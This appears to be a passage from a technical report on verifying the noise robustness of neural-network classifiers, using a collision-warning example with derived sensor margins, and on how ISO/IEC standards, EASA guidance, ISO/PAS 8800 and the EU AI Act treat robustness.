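| Remaining assumptions | The sensors detect the vehicle, their errors stay within the margin, the driver and brakes perform as expected, and the vehicle ahead keeps its speed |

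Without noise, the classifier always warns in time, but at 25 m/s it has no distance to spare. The worst noise raises the distance reading and lowers the speed reading by 0.03 each. The classifier still warns if:

V/25 − 0.03 ≥ (1.5V + V²/10)/100 + 0.03

This simplifies to V(25 − V) ≥ 60, which gives the range in the table. At 24 m/s, the driver needs 93.6 metres. If the vehicle is 93 metres away but the sensors report 95 metres and 23.5 m/s, the classifier compares 0.95 with 0.94 and outputs "clear".

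Adding 0.07 to the score for "collision" solves the problem at every speed. The classifier then warns up to 7 metres earlier, so it also gives more false alarms.

Unlike ordinary noise robustness, the traced requirement demands the correct label and applies only where a missed warning is dangerous. It does not rule out noise turning "clear" into an unnecessary warning. Whether the system can tolerate such warnings is a separate question, since drivers may start ignoring a system that warns too often.

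This method is much harder to apply to images because nobody can write such a formula for them. Developers therefore usually check a box of inputs around each labelled test image, as in the Airbus runway study, and have to argue separately that those images represent real use.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a framework that University of York researchers published in 2021, gives a procedure for such tracing. Engineers derive the learned component's requirements from the system's safety requirements. They then collect evidence from the data, training, verification and deployment stages, each of which supports its own part of the safety argument. The component's requirements must cover both performance and robustness. Robustness here includes operating conditions such as lighting, so a proof for small pixel errors would meet only part of the robustness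 requirement.

### Justifying a margin from sensor data

The 3-metre margin in the example needs evidence too. Engineers can compare the distance sensor with a more accurate reference instrument and record the errors. Suppose they make 3,000 independent measurements and the largest error is 2.6 metres. The calculation used for noise trials without a label change then gives 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of future errors will exceed 2.6 metres. The calculation does not require the errors to follow a bell curve. Rounding the margin up to 3 metres adds a small reserve.

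If 3,000 speed measurements also stay within their margin, at most 0.2% of readings will have an error outside either margin, with at least 90% confidence. At 10 readings a second, that is up to 72 such readings an hour. Most will do no harm, because the vehicle ahead is far away or the error is in the safe direction. The safety case has to include an argument that the rest are acceptable.

The measurements must also come from the conditions in which the car will drive. Errors recorded on dry days may be little help in predicting errors in heavy rain, and a sensor may become less accurate at longer distances or as it ages. Engineers can set a separate margin for each condition or use the largest one throughout.

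Photographing a still scene many times under constant light shows how much a camera's noise changes each pixel. Suppose the noise in a 1,024-pixel image is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels. A box that contains 99.9% of the noisy images needs a half-width of about 10 grey levels, or 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is close to the noise level at which the verifier left almost half of the Airbus images undecided.

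A developer might instead report the largest margin the verifier can prove. This margin is useful for comparing classifiers, but it is evidence of safety only if sensor data show that real errors are smaller.

### What the ISO/IEC standards ask for

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods. It lets the developer choose the size of the disturbance but requires a precise statement of what they checked.

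The standard defines stability as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies, so the two are opposites. The accompanying notes distinguish them more usefully by linking stability to noise and sensitivity to informative changes, which an excessively invariant classifier ignores. However, the note on sensitivity says that a more sensitive network is *less* likely to respond to informative changes, which contradicts the definition and is presumably a mistake.

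To prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs, a developer must state a stability property. The criterion for judging it must specify at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected property. The property must hold for every input in that set, not just for a list of examples. Two networks can be compared fairly only if they perform the same task and are judged on the same inputs against the same objective. These rules would prevent some of the confusion between half-widths and full widths of noise boxes.

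The draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) covers statistical methods. By June 2026, ISO/IEC had closed the vote on the draft but still listed it as under development. Under the draft, developers should describe and justify the type, variability and intensity of each disturbance. They must also set thresholds before the assessment and justify them.

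The draft also requires developers to test each disturbance separately, where possible, and in meaningful combinations. Combinations matter because errors in two readings can change a label when an error of the same size in either one alone would not, as in the collision example. Developers must consider the effect of a change in arithmetic at deployment, and repeat the assessment during use as often as the risk requires.

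Several measures are possible, including the loss of accuracy under noise, the share of tests that fail, and the estimated probability of a violation. Each has weaknesses that a safety case should address:

- A small loss of accuracy does not imply good accuracy. With a permitted loss of 3 points, a classifier that falls from 60% to 58% passes, while one that falls from 95% to 91% fails.
- The draft counts a system as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, 7 failures in 1,000 tests are a pass, although the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1.3%.
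- The draft treats low entropy, which means that the classifier spreads little probability over other classes, as a sign of robustness. But entropy, like confidence, depends on the scale of the scores, which does not affect the decision boundary.

Developers can avoid the second problem by comparing the upper bound with the threshold instead of the measured rate.

### Aircraft and cars

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* what it expects from companies seeking approval for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Applicants choose their own measures and acceptable levels of stability and robustness, and must document these choices. The disturbances they use to measure stability should represent the conditions in which the system will operate.

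EASA uses "stability" for the effect of ordinary fluctuations such as sensor noise. It reserves "robustness" for adverse conditions, including snow, fog, inputs from outside the intended operating conditions, and inputs chosen to cause errors. Noise robustness as defined by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani would therefore mostly count as stability.

Applicants should verify stability across the whole range of operating conditions, including unusual cases. EASA considers formal methods promising for checking robustness but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations, so applicants would still need an argument about the remaining inputs. EASA also suggests using solvers to find damaging inputs and adding them to the training data.

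EASA also expects applicants to analyse how changes in training, such as different random starting weights, affect the result, and to check any later conversion or compression of the network. A single robustness proof cannot reveal problems from these sources. EASA does not currently accept systems that keep learning in use, which is one way to meet Kurd and Kelly's demand for repeatable behaviour. The draft ISO/IEC standard permits such learning but requires robustness tests on both the old and the new data.

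EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting these expectations. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out. EASA (2024) reported that the project had assessed methods and tools on complex aviation examples, with robustness as one of its three main subjects. The project also proposed a general development process.

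The guidance is not yet binding. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a further version, which adds systems that can operate without a person present. Meanwhile, EASA is turning the earlier version into regulations. It published a first proposal on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). A second proposal, applying the general framework to particular areas of aviation, was due in 2026 (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*).

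Industry is writing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, for developing and certifying aircraft and ground equipment that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, later listed the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

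In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles. It supplements the existing standards on faults in vehicle electronics and on hazards that arise without a fault. Under it, developers derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's and build an argument that the component meets them. They would also derive a noise margin from the vehicle's hazards and sensors, as in the collision example.

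### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article does not specify a noise margin or require a formal proof.

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act treats errors and faults in a system or its surroundings as a matter of robustness, which developers may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. A braking system could therefore rely partly on a second sensor instead of a more robust classifier. The article treats inputs that an attacker designs to cause mistakes as a matter of cybersecurity. This division resembles the one between random and worst-case noise. Developers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare its robustness. In *Robustness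 and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with those of machine-learning research.

The duty does not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU postponed the original deadline for high-risk systems, 2 August 2026, through an amendment that took effect on 27 July. Stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. EASA is writing the Act's high-risk requirements into its own aviation rules.

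One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. If a developer follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, the system is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, still describes the standard on accuracy and robustness as a draft. Until the EU recognises a final version, developers have to make their own case that a level of robustness is appropriate.
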